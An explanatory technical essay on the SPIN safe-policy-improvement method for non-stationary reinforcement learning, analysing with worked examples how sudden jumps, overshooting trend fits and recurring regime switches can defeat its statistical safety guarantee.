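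In the pseudocode, every candidate has to beat the original safe policy, even if an earlier candidate has passed the test. SPIN searches again after another $\delta$ episodes, and if the new candidate fails, the original policy runs.

The test also applies to average performance over the next $\delta$ episodes, not to each episode. With $\delta = 8$, a candidate could pass despite one terrible episode if the other seven made up for it.

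### The premises of the theorem

Chandak and colleagues prove that the intervals are right in the long run. The argument has five premises:

1. The environment changes for outside reasons, whatever the agent does.
2. The performance of every policy follows a fixed combination of the chosen basis functions, up to and including the future episode.
3. The noise around that trend averages zero and is independent from one episode to the next.
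4. Every past policy gave every action in every state more than some fixed minimum probability.
5. The trajectories (the records of states, actions and rewards in each episode) are independent of one another.

The conclusion is that, as the number of past episodes $k$ grows without limit, the probability that the interval contains the true future performance approaches $1-\alpha$.

Most of the proof comes from an econometrics theorem by Djogbenou, MacKinnon and Nielsen, which shows that the wild bootstrap gives the right distribution for regression coefficients in the limit. A forecast is a fixed combination of the coefficients, so the result applies to forecasts too. The theorem requires bounded noise, so the proof needs the minimum probability to keep importance weights from becoming arbitrarily large.

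The assumption that trajectories are independent is hard to reconcile with SPIN, which chooses each policy from earlier data. What happened on Monday therefore affects which doses the patient gets on Friday. In *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that episodes are not independent in this situation. They expect the paper's results to hold anyway, but did not prove it.

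Rescaling time causes another mismatch. The theorem assumes that the waves stay fixed as the record grows, but dividing time by the length of the record stretches them. A trend that fits after 100 episodes may therefore not fit after 1,000.

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), a paper on evaluating policies in fixed environments, states that bootstrap intervals have strong guarantees as the data grow without limit but none for the finite samples available in practice. It adds, however, that people consider them safe enough for high-risk medical predictions.

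Importance sampling makes small samples especially risky. In the two-dose example, the old policy gives a large dose 10% of the time and the new one 80%. If the return is −1 for a small dose and −2 for a large one, the old policy's performance is −1.1 and the new policy's is worse, at −1.8. There is a 35% chance that ten days of test data include no large dose. In that case, the estimates are −1 every day for the old policy and −0.22 every day for the new one. Both curves fit with zero error, so both intervals shrink to a point. The new policy's lower limit of −0.22 is above the old policy's upper limit of −1, so the new policy passes the test even though it is worse.

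The environment in this example never changes and all five premises hold, yet a bad candidate would pass at least 35% of the time instead of 5%. With 100 days of test data, the chance of seeing no large dose falls to about 0.003%.

Reusing test data adds a further error. Ideally, each test would use only episodes not used in earlier tests, but that would leave little data for each one. SPIN instead adds the new test episodes to the old ones and tests every candidate on all of them, so a lucky stretch of days that helped one bad candidate pass can also help the next. Chandak and colleagues accept this because reusing the data narrows the intervals, and they judge from their experiments that the error can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming a stationary environment.

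### Results in two simulators

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on two simulated tasks. In one, a system recommends products to a user whose interest in each product rises and falls with the seasons. The safe policy recommends products in proportion to how rewarding they are at the start. The other task is the diabetes simulator described earlier, in which the patient's insulin sensitivity and other body parameters oscillate between two known settings. Here the safe policy is close to the best one for the patient's initial state, as a doctor might set it on a first visit.

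Each task ran at four speeds of change, from 0 (stationary) to 3, with a target of at most 5% violations. A violation means that the policy SPIN returned performed worse than the safe one. The researchers compared SPIN with the 2015 method of Thomas and colleagues, which puts intervals around average past performance and so assumes that nothing changes. They ran 1,000 hyperparameter settings for each method, task and speed, and averaged over all of them instead of picking the best. This is a fairer test than most because users rarely know the best settings in advance, but an average near 5% can include individual settings with much higher violation rates.

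The table shows the percentage of violations in the recommender task. The first two methods split their data evenly between training and testing, and the third used all its data for training.

| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

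SPIN slightly exceeded its target at the two higher speeds. This could be due to a trend that doesn't fit, too little data or the reuse of test episodes, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Using 75% of the data for training lowered the violations to 3.6, 5.1 and 5.4%, but it reduced the improvement over the safe policy, because a small test set makes the test harder to pass.

Most of the protection comes from the safety test. Forecasting without it led to a worse policy almost 40% of the time. The quantity maximized in the search mattered much less, and maximizing the forecast itself instead of its lower limit gave violation rates of 4.9, 6.3 and 7.1%.

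SPIN's caution reduces its improvement over the safe policy when the environment does not change. At speed 0, SPIN improved by 0.62 on the paper's normalized scale, compared with 0.85 for the method that assumes no change. At speed 1, SPIN improved more, by 0.28 compared with 0.12. In the diabetes task, both methods improved on the safe policy by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept violations near the target.

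The diabetes figures are less precise. Nobody knows exactly how well a policy performs in that simulator, so Chandak and colleagues compared average returns in each episode across the runs in which a new policy was active. A few bad policies can go unnoticed in such an average if the rest are good. They also ran only one trial per setting, compared with ten for the recommender, because the simulator is slow.

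### Why slow change can be more dangerous

In the recommender task, the method that assumes no change did worst at the slowest nonzero speed, even though its assumption was closer to true there than at faster speeds. It had 19.8% violations, compared with 11.9% at the fastest speed. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the width of the intervals. Fast change makes past returns fluctuate a lot, and this noise widens the intervals, so the method mostly keeps the safe policy. Slow change produces less fluctuation, so the intervals are narrow enough for a candidate policy to pass, but they surround an average of past returns that no longer describes future ones.

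The explanation is plausible. The method's improvement shrank from 0.12 to 0.07 at higher speeds, as it would if updates became rarer, though it would also shrink if the updates were worse. Violations were zero at speed 0, so the danger can't keep growing as change slows down. It must peak at some intermediate speed, which presumably depends on how much data the method has and how noisy the data are.

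SPIN showed the opposite pattern, with violations rising from 4.7% to 6.6% as change sped up. Its errors come from a poor curve fit, and faster oscillations are harder to fit with a few waves.

### Jumps were not part of the tests

The only changes the supplementary material describes are seasonal cycles and oscillations. "Oscillating between two configurations" could conceivably mean sudden switching, but nothing in the description suggests this. Neither task includes a one-off break such as an illness or a damaged sensor.

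The experiments did test a milder failure of the trend assumption. Body parameters in the diabetes simulator feed into nonlinear differential equations, so even a regular oscillation in insulin sensitivity produces a performance curve of unknown shape. Chandak and colleagues also varied the size of the Fourier basis from 2 to 5, deliberately including sizes too small to capture the trend. SPIN's rate of safety violations still stayed near the target. This is decent evidence that the method tolerates small errors throughout the fitted curve, but not that it tolerates a jump, which makes the curve badly wrong from one episode onwards.

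According to the paper, if the series contains jumps or breaks, "the behavior of the proposed method is not ensured to be safe".

Some NeurIPS reviewers doubted the assumption even for problems without jumps. One noted that the method relies on a linear model whose basis functions seem to be known in advance. Another asked how many real problems are smooth enough, and how much data the method needs before it is safe to use. The theorem doesn't specify an amount of data because it holds only in the limit.

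### What came after SPIN

An appendix to *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) extends the forecast from the average return to the whole distribution of returns. The method estimates the probability that each past episode's return fell below a chosen threshold, fits a trend to those probabilities and applies the wild bootstrap. Repeating this for several thresholds gives a band around the future distribution. This would help a patient for whom the risk of a very bad day matters more than the average day. The method still requires smooth change.

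In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption that the agent's actions don't affect how the environment changes. Their example is a robot that gets a return of 8 a day by walking or 10 by running, but running wears out its motors and lowers all later returns. Running gives the higher return on any given day, so a method that attributes the wear to outside causes recommends running every day, and the robot deteriorates.

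The OPEN method predicts a policy's next performance from its recent performances instead of from the episode number. It allows the environment to change as long as the way it changes stays the same. This covers some jumps, such as those in a series that alternates between levels in a regular pattern, but not the failure of a motor that wears out without any visible effect until it breaks.

OPEN's results also cast some doubt on Fourier-based forecasts, the type SPIN uses. In the diabetes simulator, where the changes don't depend on actions, OPEN predicted future performance better than a Fourier-based forecast did. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the Fourier basis, which extrapolates less well and is more sensitive to the number of terms. However, OPEN cannot replace SPIN's safety test, because it gives only a single predicted value with no interval around it. Chandak and colleagues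 warn that using it unmodified in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible".

Some recent work on safe reinforcement learning forecasts the environment instead of the policy's performance. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), a predictor estimates future conditions that matter for safety, and the constraints on the agent change accordingly. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts the agent's actions when the predicted change is larger than the agent can recover from. This could help with changes that build up over several episodes. But if the recent data contain no sign of a coming illness, the predicted change will be close to zero the night before, and the restrictions will not apply.

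## Which jumps defeat the guarantee, and how

A jump can mislead a safety test like SPIN's in two ways. If it comes after the last recorded episode, the data contain no sign of it. If it comes within the record, it distorts the fitted curve, and the forecast can stay wrong long after the change.

In this example, a safe policy has a performance of 5 in every episode, and a candidate has a performance of 8 until it suddenly drops to 3. Estimates of both vary around these values with a standard deviation of 2. The test uses the last 100 episodes to forecast each policy's performance in the next one. It approves the candidate if the lower limit of the candidate's forecast is above the upper limit of the safe policy's forecast. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong.

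Two simplifications keep the arithmetic short. The figures below use the expected value of every estimate instead of random draws, so in a real run each threshold would come somewhat earlier or later. They also use textbook confidence intervals, which assume that all episodes are equally noisy. SPIN's bootstrap intervals and Fourier curves would shift the counts. (A standard deviation of 2 is generous too, considering how noisy importance sampling is.)

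### A jump after the last recorded episode

Suppose the candidate has earned 8 throughout the record. If the test fits a horizontal line, the candidate's lower limit is 7.6 and the safe policy's upper limit is 5.4, so the candidate passes. That night its performance drops to 3. No test of the data could have prevented this, because the record would be the same without the drop. The trend assumption held for all 100 recorded episodes and failed only afterwards, so the record would also pass a goodness-of-fit test, which Chandak and colleagues suggest as a possible way to warn users.

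What remains is the question of how often such jumps happen. If each episode has a 1% chance of one, the chance of at least one in the next 10 episodes is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

An algorithm that approves the candidate every time therefore breaks a 5% guarantee for the tenth episode, even if its test never errs about the past. The guarantee holds only if the jump rate is at most $1 - 0.95^{1/10}$, or about 0.5% per episode. If the test errs 2.5% of the time, this limit falls to about 0.26%.

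Only jumps that make the candidate perform worse than the safe policy count toward this rate. If one jump in five does so, the environment can jump at five times this rate.

A shorter horizon lowers the chance that a jump occurs within it. With the same 1% rate, the chance is 2.0% over two episodes, 3.9% over four, 5.9% over six and 7.7% over eight, which are the update intervals in SPIN's experiments. CSET's *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI* reports a similar pattern in COVID-19 forecasting, where the models that worked were mostly those that predicted only five days ahead. But a shorter horizon only makes the next test come sooner, and that test may still miss the jump.

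The rate itself is hard to establish. Showing with 95% confidence that harmful jumps occur in fewer than 0.5% of episodes takes about 584 consecutive episodes without one. For a patient with day-long episodes, that is over a year and a half, and the calculation assumes that the rate never changes. Such a calculation would have been of little use in early 2020. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of more than 109,000 cases at a German university hospital, notes that nobody could foresee at the start of the pandemic how far the data would change, so its models could be adjusted only in retrospect.

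Economists have long faced this problem in forecasting. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) argue in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that structural breaks, especially "location shifts" in which the average value of the data changes, cause forecasts to fail, and that a misspecified model rarely does so by itself. The Economics Observatory also identifies a location shift after the forecast as the basic cause of failure. This is consistent with Chandak and colleagues' result in the diabetes simulator, where SPIN stayed near its target even though its curve had the wrong shape.

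### A recent jump

The table compares two tests for the case where the drop from 8 to 3 is already in the data. One fits a horizontal line, and so assumes a constant level, and the other fits a sloping line. The safe policy's upper limit is 5.40 with the horizontal line and 5.80 with the sloping one.

| Episodes since the drop | Constant level: forecast | Constant level: lower limit | Linear trend: forecast | Linear trend: lower limit |
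|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 8.00 | 7.20 |
| 6 | 7.70 | 7.24 | 6.85 | 5.93 |
| 7 | 7.65 | 7.18 | 6.66 | 5.74 |
| 39 | 6.05 | 5.42 | 2.45 | 1.49 |
| 40 | 6.00 | 5.37 | 2.36 | 1.41 |

The constant-level test still approves the candidate 39 episodes after the drop. The candidate has been worse than the safe policy for all 39, but the full record of 61 episodes at 8 and 39 at 3 still averages 6.05. The linear test approves it up to 6 episodes after the drop.

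The jump widens the intervals, because the test estimates the noise from the scatter around the fitted line and the drop adds to that scatter. The constant-level interval grows from 0.40 on each side to 0.63. Without this widening, the test would keep approving the candidate until 44 episodes after the drop, only five episodes longer than it does with it.

The linear test reacts faster because it gives recent episodes more weight. The latest episode contributes 4% of its forecast, compared with 1% for the constant-level test. A Fourier curve made of a constant and four half-frequency cosines, which SPIN presumably used, reacts even faster because it gives the latest episode a weight of about 9%. Under the same simplifications, it approves the candidate only up to one episode after the drop.

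Forecasts that react faster make real improvements harder to approve, because they depend heavily on a few episodes and therefore on the noise in them. When nothing jumps, a candidate has to be ahead by 0.8 to pass the constant-level test, 1.6 to pass the linear test and 2.4 to pass the test with cosines.

SPIN also tests only once per batch of $\delta$ episodes. With $\delta = 8$, a candidate whose performance drops right after it passes the test will run for eight episodes before any curve can reflect the drop.

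### An old jump that the trend exaggerates

In the table, the linear forecast after 39 episodes is 2.45, although the candidate earns 3. The forecast is too low because it fits a steady decline to a sudden drop and extends that decline past the last episode. Here the error is harmless, because it makes a bad candidate look worse. After an upward jump, the same error can get a bad candidate approved.

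Suppose the candidate's performance starts at −6, then jumps to 4 and stays there. It is always worse than the safe policy, whose performance is 5. When 66 of the 100 episodes come after the jump, the linear forecast is 7.4 and its lower limit is about 6.0. That is above the safe policy's upper limit of 5.8, so the test wrongly approves the candidate.

The cause lies in the weights. For a forecast of episode 101, the linear fit gives episode $i$ the weight

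$$w_i = \frac{1}{100} + \frac{i - 50.5}{1650}.$$

This is zero for episode 34 and negative before it. All 100 weights add up to 1. The first 34 add up to −0.34, so the last 66 add up to 1.34, and the forecast is

$$-0.34 \times (-6) + 1.34 \times 4 = 7.4.$$

The bad early episodes raise the forecast because they make the line steeper. The negative weights also let SPIN predict that a steadily improving policy will overtake another, so it can't simply drop them.

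In a long record, let time $u$ run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The weights are then proportional to $6u - 2$, which is negative in the first third. If a fraction $f$ of the record lies after the jump, the total weight on that part is

$$\int_{1-f}^{1} (6u - 2)\,du = 4f - 3f^2 = 1 + (1-f)(3f-1).$$

A total weight of 1 would give the correct forecast, so the forecast overshoots by a fraction $(1-f)(3f-1)$ of the jump. This fraction is negative while less than a third of the record lies after the jump, so the forecast still lags. It peaks at one third when $f = 2/3$, where all the negative weights fall on episodes before the jump and all the positive ones on episodes after it. It then shrinks to zero as the old episodes leave the window.

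In the example, the test wrongly approves the candidate when between 57 and 74 of the 100 episodes lie after the jump. More data would make this worse, because the overshoot does not depend on the length of the record, while the intervals narrow as the record grows and so offer less protection. With unlimited data, the test would approve the candidate whenever between 39% and 95% of the record lay after the jump.

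The constant-level test correctly rejects the candidate in this case, because its forecast is the average of 34 episodes at −6 and 66 at 4, which is 0.6. A test that allows for change can therefore be less safe than one that ignores it, if the change has a different shape from the one the first test assumes.

Forecasting further ahead makes the overshoot larger. A forecast for the eighth future episode instead of the next one can overshoot by 43% of the jump. The same error can affect the forecast for the safe policy. If the safe policy's return fell from 15 to 5 with 66 episodes left in the record, its linear forecast is 1.6. A candidate that always earns 4 then passes, even though it earns less than the safe policy's current 5.

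A Fourier curve overshoots too, but less. With a constant and four half-frequency cosines, the overshoot peaks at about a fifth of the jump's size, about 22 episodes after the jump. For the candidate that rose from −6 to 4, the forecast at that point is about 5.9. The safe policy's upper limit with this curve is about 6.2, so the test rejects the candidate, but a candidate with a jump roughly two and a half times as large would pass. Adding more cosines makes the overshoot peak sooner after the jump but does not remove it. In a long record, the peak settles at about 18% of the jump's size.

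The trouble comes from using one set of coefficients $w$ for the entire record. Econometricians often allow the coefficients to change. *Structural Breaks in Time Series (2018)* reviews regressions with several breaks at unknown dates, in which either all the coefficients change or only some do. Changing only some would suit a policy whose level jumps while its seasonal pattern persists, and it gives more precise estimates because the fixed coefficients are estimated from the whole record. With the break in the right place, neither the 8-to-3 drop nor the old upward jump would distort the forecast for long, but a jump after the data end still would.

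### Sorting sudden changes by their effect on the comparison

The guarantee compares two policies, so an event's effect on the difference between them matters more than its physical size. Even a change in equipment may have no effect. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of hospital prediction models, found no data shift when two hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. At another hospital, the data did shift when staff changed how many D-dimer tests (for blood clots) and BNP tests (for heart failure) they ordered.

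| Change | A possible cause | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies shift equally | A new fixed fee lowers every episode's reward | None, because the difference is unchanged |
| The ranking reverses | A motor fails that only the candidate relies on | Broken until the test reacts |
| A brief pulse | A patient's infusion site is blocked for a day | At risk for that episode only |
| The slope changes | A seal fails and grit starts to wear down a joint | Broken later, when the candidate falls behind |
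| The variance changes | Demand swings more widely around the same average | Intervals may be too narrow |
| The reward is redefined | A clinic raises the penalty for low glucose | Old returns measure the wrong thing |
| Rarely visited states change | A seldom-used corridor becomes slippery | The data barely show the change |

If a jump shifts the performance of both policies equally, the shift cancels out when they are compared. A least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of estimates, so if both policies lose 10 in the same episodes, both forecasts move by the same amount, including any overshoot. The intervals widen, and the lead a candidate needs in the linear test rises from 1.6 to at most 2.8, so a candidate that is ahead by 3 still passes.

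Shifting every return by the same amount can make importance sampling estimates noisier, because importance sampling multiplies the shift by the weights. In the earlier two-dose example, the new policy's daily estimate is either 0.22 or 16, with a standard deviation of 4.7. If a fee lowers the return of both doses by 10, the estimate becomes −2 or −64, and the standard deviation rises to 18.6. The difference between the two policies' expected returns is unchanged, but measuring the new policy's return with the same precision now takes about fifteen times as many days.

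In the 8-to-3 example the ranking reversed, which the guarantee is meant to prevent. In an MDP, this usually happens because the transitions change, so that an action that used to lead to a good state now leads to a bad one. It can also happen because the rewards change, for instance if a shop stops paying commission on the products that the candidate recommends most.

A pulse can make the guarantee fail without warning if it hits the episode that the guarantee covers, but one that ends earlier mostly makes the test more conservative. Suppose the candidate earns 8 in 99 of 100 episodes and −12 in the other. If the −12 comes in the latest episode, the linear forecast falls to 7.2 and the lower limit to about 6.1, so the candidate still passes. If it comes in the first episode, the forecast rises to 8.4, because a bad start makes the line slope upwards.

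A change of slope involves no jump in performance at all. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane (2019)* uses a formula for such a kink, which with different letters is

$$y_t = a + bt + c \cdot \max(0,\, t - T_1).$$

The slope is $b$ up to time $T_1$ and $b + c$ afterwards, and the two lines meet at $T_1$. The kink defeats the linear test only if it is sharp enough. If the candidate's performance stays at 8 and then starts to fall by 0.1 per episode, the test stops approving it after 28 episodes, just before it falls behind the safe policy. If its performance falls by 0.5 per episode, it falls behind after 6 episodes, but the test keeps approving it through the eleventh, when its next performance will be 2.

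The guarantee concerns expected returns, so a change in variance alone does not break it, but such a change can invalidate the interval. If the standard deviation rises from 2 to 10 in the last 10 of the 100 episodes, a textbook interval averages the extra noise over all 100, although the linear forecast depends most on the last 10. Each limit is then wrong over 11% of the time instead of 2.5%. SPIN's wild bootstrap was designed for unequal noise, so a change in variance should affect it less, at least with enough data.

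A redefined reward is the easiest change to repair. When someone has deliberately changed the formula, the date of the change is known. The operator can remove the jump from the series by recomputing all past rewards with the new formula, but only if the records contain everything the formula needs, such as states and actions. A completely new task, one of Chandak and colleagues' examples of a sudden change, may also bring states and actions that the old data do not cover.

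Changes in rarely visited states are probably the most dangerous. In the two-dose example, suppose the return of a large dose falls from 2 to 0. The old policy gives a large dose on only 10% of days, so its own performance slips from 1.1 to 0.9, which is hard to detect. The new policy's performance falls from 1.8 to 0.2. The change doesn't appear in the data until the old policy next gives a large dose. If the old policy gave large doses on 1% of days, that would take 100 days on average. SPIN requires every action to have some minimum probability, which ensures that evidence arrives eventually, but not that it arrives soon.

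### A robot that loses a leg

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) damaged a six-legged robot in several ways and recorded how fast it walked with a standard hand-designed gait. They then let it search for a better gait. The speeds below are in meters per second, and those in the last column are medians.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the search |
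|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair of a leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Losing one leg cut the speed of the standard gait by five sixths. Nothing in the robot's earlier walks could have predicted this drop, so a forecast of speed made the day before would have been wrong by 0.20, whatever curve it fitted to the earlier data. The size of the drop is also a poor measure of the damage, because the standard gait was no slower with two legs missing than with one.

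The ranking of the gaits changed too. Before any damage, the researchers had used a simulator to build a map of about 13,000 gaits and their expected speeds. When the robot lost its middle left leg, large areas of fast gaits on this map became useless. The good gaits that remained included those that hardly used that leg.

The robot recovered quickly without any forecast. Once it sensed a drop in performance, it tried the gait that looked most promising, corrected the map for that gait and similar ones, and repeated this until a gait reached at least 90% of the best speed that the map still predicted. Across the four kinds of damage, recovery took a median of about one minute and eight trials, and most runs needed no more than 16 trials. Cully and colleagues give good evidence that a system can adapt to a jump, but their method does not guarantee safety. The robot has to try gaits that might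 fail, which is acceptable for a slow walk in a laboratory but much less acceptable when the system is dosing insulin.

The size of the jump also depends on the policy. *Hierarchical learning control for autonomous robots inspired by central nervous system (2024)* describes a controller that kept a simulated six-legged robot moving after a front, middle or hind leg failed. The other five legs changed their rhythm and shared the load, and the robot still crossed a gap in the ground, though with a slower gait. The damage was as sudden as in the experiments with the real robot, but a safety test that only measures whether the robot gets across would have shown no jump.

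### Decision systems in spring 2020

The pandemic changed the environment of many automated systems at nearly the same time. Most of the systems with published figures are prediction models that feed into decisions, not reinforcement learning policies, but both fail because they rely on the near future resembling the recent past.

The grocery delivery company Instacart uses a model to predict whether a store has an item in stock. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that an accuracy measure for this model fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March, after customers had begun to stockpile toilet paper, wipes and eggs almost overnight. According to Instacart, disrupted supply chains and labor shortages also made stocks fluctuate rapidly.

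Instacart's engineers responded by training the model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updating its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June the measure was back to about 85%. Instacart's director of machine learning called this a tradeoff between the amount of data and its freshness. The 8-to-3 example has the same tradeoff. If the constant-level test used the last 10 episodes instead of the last 100, it would reject the candidate one episode after the drop instead of 40, but a candidate would need a lead of 2.9 instead of 0.8 to pass in normal times.

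*A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) describes two more cases. At the clothing company Stitch Fix, sales of leggings and similar items rose by 350% in a quarter, and the human stylists who choose from the algorithm's suggestions had to make up for what it missed. Facebook's translation systems had to process terms that were not in their training data. This is an extreme form of a change in rarely visited states, because the old data contained no such states.

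In hospitals, the change was less abrupt. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. In the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case, the model flagged 9% of patients per day. Over the next four weeks the share rose to 11%, 15%, 21% and 23%. This rise is a jump for a program that is updated monthly, but a steep slope for one that makes a new forecast every day. With daily forecasts, a linear trend would have followed the rise fairly well for a few weeks, then overshot when the share leveled off.

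The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses reported too many of them. It is less clear that the model had become worse. Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, and they point out that the remaining patients were sicker on average because hospitals had canceled elective surgery. From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, alerts per day rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so nurses had more work whether or not the alerts were right.

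Lyft's experience is the closest to reinforcement learning. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) reports that demand for rides fell sharply in early 2020, while many drivers stayed on for the first weeks. Recovery took about two years and differed from place to place, with smaller shocks from stimulus payments, new variants of the virus and gas prices. Lyft concluded that its algorithms had to withstand shocks better, and built a system for matching drivers with riders that learns from each trip in real time. Earlier systems typically learned from a fixed set of historical data and then ran for a long period before the next update. Weeks of experiments in most of Lyft's markets gave good evidence that the new system is better on average, but they don't guarantee how it will perform on a particular future day.

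Even a shock of this size need not change which policy is better. *Route Optimization via Environment-Aware Deep Network and Reinforcement Learning (2021)* compared several methods for routing taxis, month by month from January to June 2020. The outbreak in March changed what drivers could earn, but the paper's own method had the highest average hourly income both before and after it, on weekdays and weekends. If a safety test had approved this method in February, with one of the others as the safe policy, its guarantee would have held through the outbreak. The size of the lead did change. In June the method's earnings were back at their March level, while the others' were still low.

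## Regime switches: sudden changes that recur

Many sudden changes recur, unlike permanent ones such as a robot losing a leg. A patient recovers from one infection and catches another, and a road is congested every morning and clear by noon. Such an environment switches between regimes, which are sets of conditions that persist for a while and may return. If a regime has occurred fifty times, there are fifty examples of how long it lasts and how the running policy performs in it, whereas a one-off jump has no earlier examples to learn from.

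When regimes follow one another at random with fixed probabilities, a policy's expected performance can be constant even though the environment keeps jumping. The trend is then smooth, as SPIN assumes, but SPIN's guarantee still fails because the noise around the trend is not independent from one episode to the next.

### Hidden modes

In *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Yeung and Zhang use elevators as an example. An office building has a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet hours, and an emergency meeting can suddenly send people from every floor to the same office. The elevator controller can't observe these modes directly, only people's requests.

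Their model, the hidden-mode Markov decision process, is a small set of MDPs, one for each mode, that share the same states and actions. In mode $m$, action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $Y_m(s,a,s')$ and earns an average reward of $r_m(s,a)$. At each step, the mode also changes from $m$ to $n$ with a fixed probability $X_{mn}$, whatever the controller does.

The hidden-mode model is a special case of a partially observable process whose hidden state is the pair of mode and state, and a move from one pair to another has probability $X_{mn}Y_m(s,a,s')$. With $M$ modes, $N$ states and $K$ actions, keeping the two factors separate reduces the number of parameters from $M^2N^2K$ to $N^2MK + M^2$. Choi and colleagues tested the model on a road with one direction blocked, where two traffic lights take turns letting cars through. The problem has eight states, two actions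 and three modes, which are traffic patterns, so the model has 393 parameters instead of 1,152. As the data grew, the hidden-mode model became accurate much faster than the general partially observable model and took less computing time.

The user has to supply the number of modes, however, and the model has no room for a mode beyond that number.

### The average over all regimes

Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, study almost the same process but do not try to identify the current regime. They prove that, in the worst case, no method can identify it better than by guessing. But the proof uses regimes that do not affect the transitions and a history that omits the rewards. A learner that sees the rewards could often tell such regimes apart if their rewards differ.

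Amiri and Magnússon ask instead what a fixed policy is worth when averaged over the regimes. Let $\mu_e$ be the share of time that the environment spends in regime $e$ in the long run. Let $P_e$ be the table of transition probabilities between states under the policy in that regime, and $r_e$ the list of expected rewards. Their first theorem is

$$v = \Big(I - \gamma \sum_e \mu_e P_e\Big)^{-1} \sum_e \mu_e r_e,$$

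where $v$ lists the expected discounted sum of rewards from each starting state and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the standard formula for a fixed environment, except that it uses averaged transitions and rewards.

The formula is correct if the regimes change only the rewards, or if the environment draws a new regime independently at every step. It is generally wrong when regimes persist and change the transitions. The proof treats the next state and the next regime as independent, but both depend on the current regime.

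For example, suppose one state pays 1 per step and another pays 0. In regime A the state stays the same with probability 0.99, and in regime B it changes with probability 0.99. Each regime persists with probability 0.95, and the discount factor is 0.9. A policy that starts in the paying state is worth 6.67 on average, but the formula gives 5.5. Averaging the two regimes makes the next state equally likely to be either one, which ignores the long stretches of regime A when the state rarely changes.

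A second theorem shows that temporal-difference learning converges to the value in the formula. This standard method corrects each state's estimated value using the estimate for the next state. In this example, it converges to 5.5, which is the wrong value. Amiri and Magnússon also simulated a radio link with four hidden channel conditions. The learned values came close to the formula's, but this experiment doesn't show that the formula matches the returns a policy would earn.

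SPIN avoids this problem because it assumes that the MDP stays the same throughout an episode. If the chain of regimes has settled into its long-run shares, a policy's performance in episode $i$ is

$$\rho(\pi, i) = \sum_e \mu_e\, \rho(\pi, M_e),$$

where $M_e$ is the MDP in regime $e$. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $i$. The performance series is therefore a horizontal line, however far apart the regimes are, and a single constant function can represent it exactly.

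### An example with two regimes

Suppose a candidate's expected return is 8 in a good regime and 2 in a bad one, and each regime persists from one episode to the next with probability 0.95. Each stay in a regime lasts 20 episodes on average. In the long run, each regime holds half the time, so the candidate's performance, averaged over the two regimes, is 5 in every episode.

Knowing the current regime changes the forecast. If the regime is good now, the chance that it will be bad $n$ episodes later is $\frac12(1 - 0.9^n)$.

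| Episodes ahead | Chance of the bad regime | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7.7 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 7.4 |
| 10 | 33% | 6.0 |
| Very many | 50% | 5.0 |

The safety guarantee is of limited use here because the candidate's average return of 5 is not its expected return in either regime. If the safe policy always earns 4, replacing it with the candidate satisfies the guarantee, even though the candidate earns only 2 in half of all episodes. The guarantee would even allow the replacement during a bad stretch, when there is a 95% chance that the next episode is bad too. An operator who could observe the regime would earn more, 5.85 on average, by running the candidate after good episodes and the safe policy after bad ones.

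Estimating the average is also harder than it looks. The candidate's expected return is always 3 above or 3 below its average, and these deviations have a correlation of 0.9 between one episode and the next. The usual standard error for the mean of $k$ episodes, $3/\sqrt{k}$, assumes no correlation. In a long record, the true standard error is larger by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.9}{1 - 0.9}} = \sqrt{19} \approx 4.4.$$

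A thousand episodes therefore contain about as much information about the average as 53 independent ones. A confidence limit calculated as if all thousand were independent is wrong about a third of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

This can easily lead to a bad update. Suppose the safe policy always earns 5.5, so the candidate is worse on average. With a record of 100 episodes, a test that fits a horizontal line and ignores the correlation approves the candidate about one time in five, when the record happens to contain many more good episodes than bad ones.

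The factor of 4.4 applies only if regime changes are the sole source of noise. Other noise weakens the correlation if it is independent between episodes. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2, as in the previous section's example, lowers the factor to about 3.7.

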